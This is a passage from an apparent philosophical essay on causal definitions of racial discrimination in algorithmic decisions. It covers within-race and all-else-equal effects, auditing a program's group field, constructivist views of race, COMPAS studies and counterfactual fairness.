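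For each of the first employer's rules, the within-race effect equals A's total influence if A → X. The all-else-equal effect, calculated with the overall qualification rate of 45% for both groups, equals A's total influence if A and X only share a cause. We don't need to know which graph is true to use Leavitt's definitions, because they concern how the employer responds to different files, not what would happen to an applicant whose group changed.

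The choice of which effect to estimate can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates. He found a preference when he estimated the within-race effect, but detected none when he estimated the all-else-equal effect.

The within-race effect suits someone who regards the difference in qualifications as part of what it means to belong to group 1. It is a poor test of whether a rule uses group, because it is negative for Rule 1, which ignores group, and zero for Rule 3, which uses it.

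### A field in a database

Leavitt takes membership of a race to depend on actual or presumed descent, so he can combine any race with any set of other features. On this view, a file that gives a white person a profile more typical of black people is "atypical, not ill-defined". A constructivist who thinks the other features help determine membership may deny that people's race and other features can be combined so freely, but it is much harder to deny this of a program's inputs.

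The entry in the group field, A*, is a separate variable from the applicant's trait, A. Even if the trait consists partly of the applicant's neighbourhood and schooling, the program stores group, neighbourhood and schooling as separate entries, and an auditor can change one without changing the others. In the town with the gentry, an auditor could tick the box for "gentry" and leave the boxes for land, title and degree empty. No such person can exist, but unless the program treats the form as invalid, it will still accept or reject the application. If unticking the "gentry" box changes the result, the program uses that box.

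This reply shows that A* can be a point in the graph, but not that A* is race. In a summary of a study on how fairness researchers conceptualise racial categories, Abdu (2023) notes that detecting discrimination depends on how researchers define those categories. Definitions vary in work on the COMPAS records. Chouldechova compared black and white defendants, while Plečko and Bareinboim compared non-white and white defendants.

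A program with no race field may also act on race in the constructivist's sense. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. In a talk of the same title, Hu (2022) argued that a constructivist theory of race answers this question better than distinguishing among race's causal effects does. If living in a certain neighbourhood is part of being black in a particular society, a lender's program that uses only the neighbourhood might count as using race, even if an auditor finds no arrow from A* to Ŷ.

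### Which evidence the objections affect

Neither objection affects what auditors learn from reading the code or changing the group field. Nor does either affect the rule for a classifier, if the records contain every entry the program read and have full support. In each case the conclusion is about A*, an entry that someone can set and that is distinct from the others.

Audits that change names still show that a model responds to names. To conclude that it responds to race, an auditor needs either a further argument, such as Weinberger's account of signals, or evidence that other changes associated with race have a similar effect.

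The objections are more serious for studies that start from a person's recorded race, such as those of COMPAS. Plečko and Bareinboim count the influence that passes through prior offences as indirect. If a heavier arrest record is part of what being black means to a court, then separating this influence from the direct effect means choosing which parts of race to hold fixed. The calculated difference between defendants with similar records stays the same, but it becomes hard to defend calling it the whole direct effect of race.

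Counterfactual fairness is the most vulnerable if A is partly made of other variables in the graph. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if all its inputs are non-descendants of A. A feature that is part of A is not an effect of A, so it would count as a non-descendant, and the proof would appear to cover a predictor that used it. But changing A could also change the feature, which would violate the proof's assumption that changing A affects only A and its descendants.
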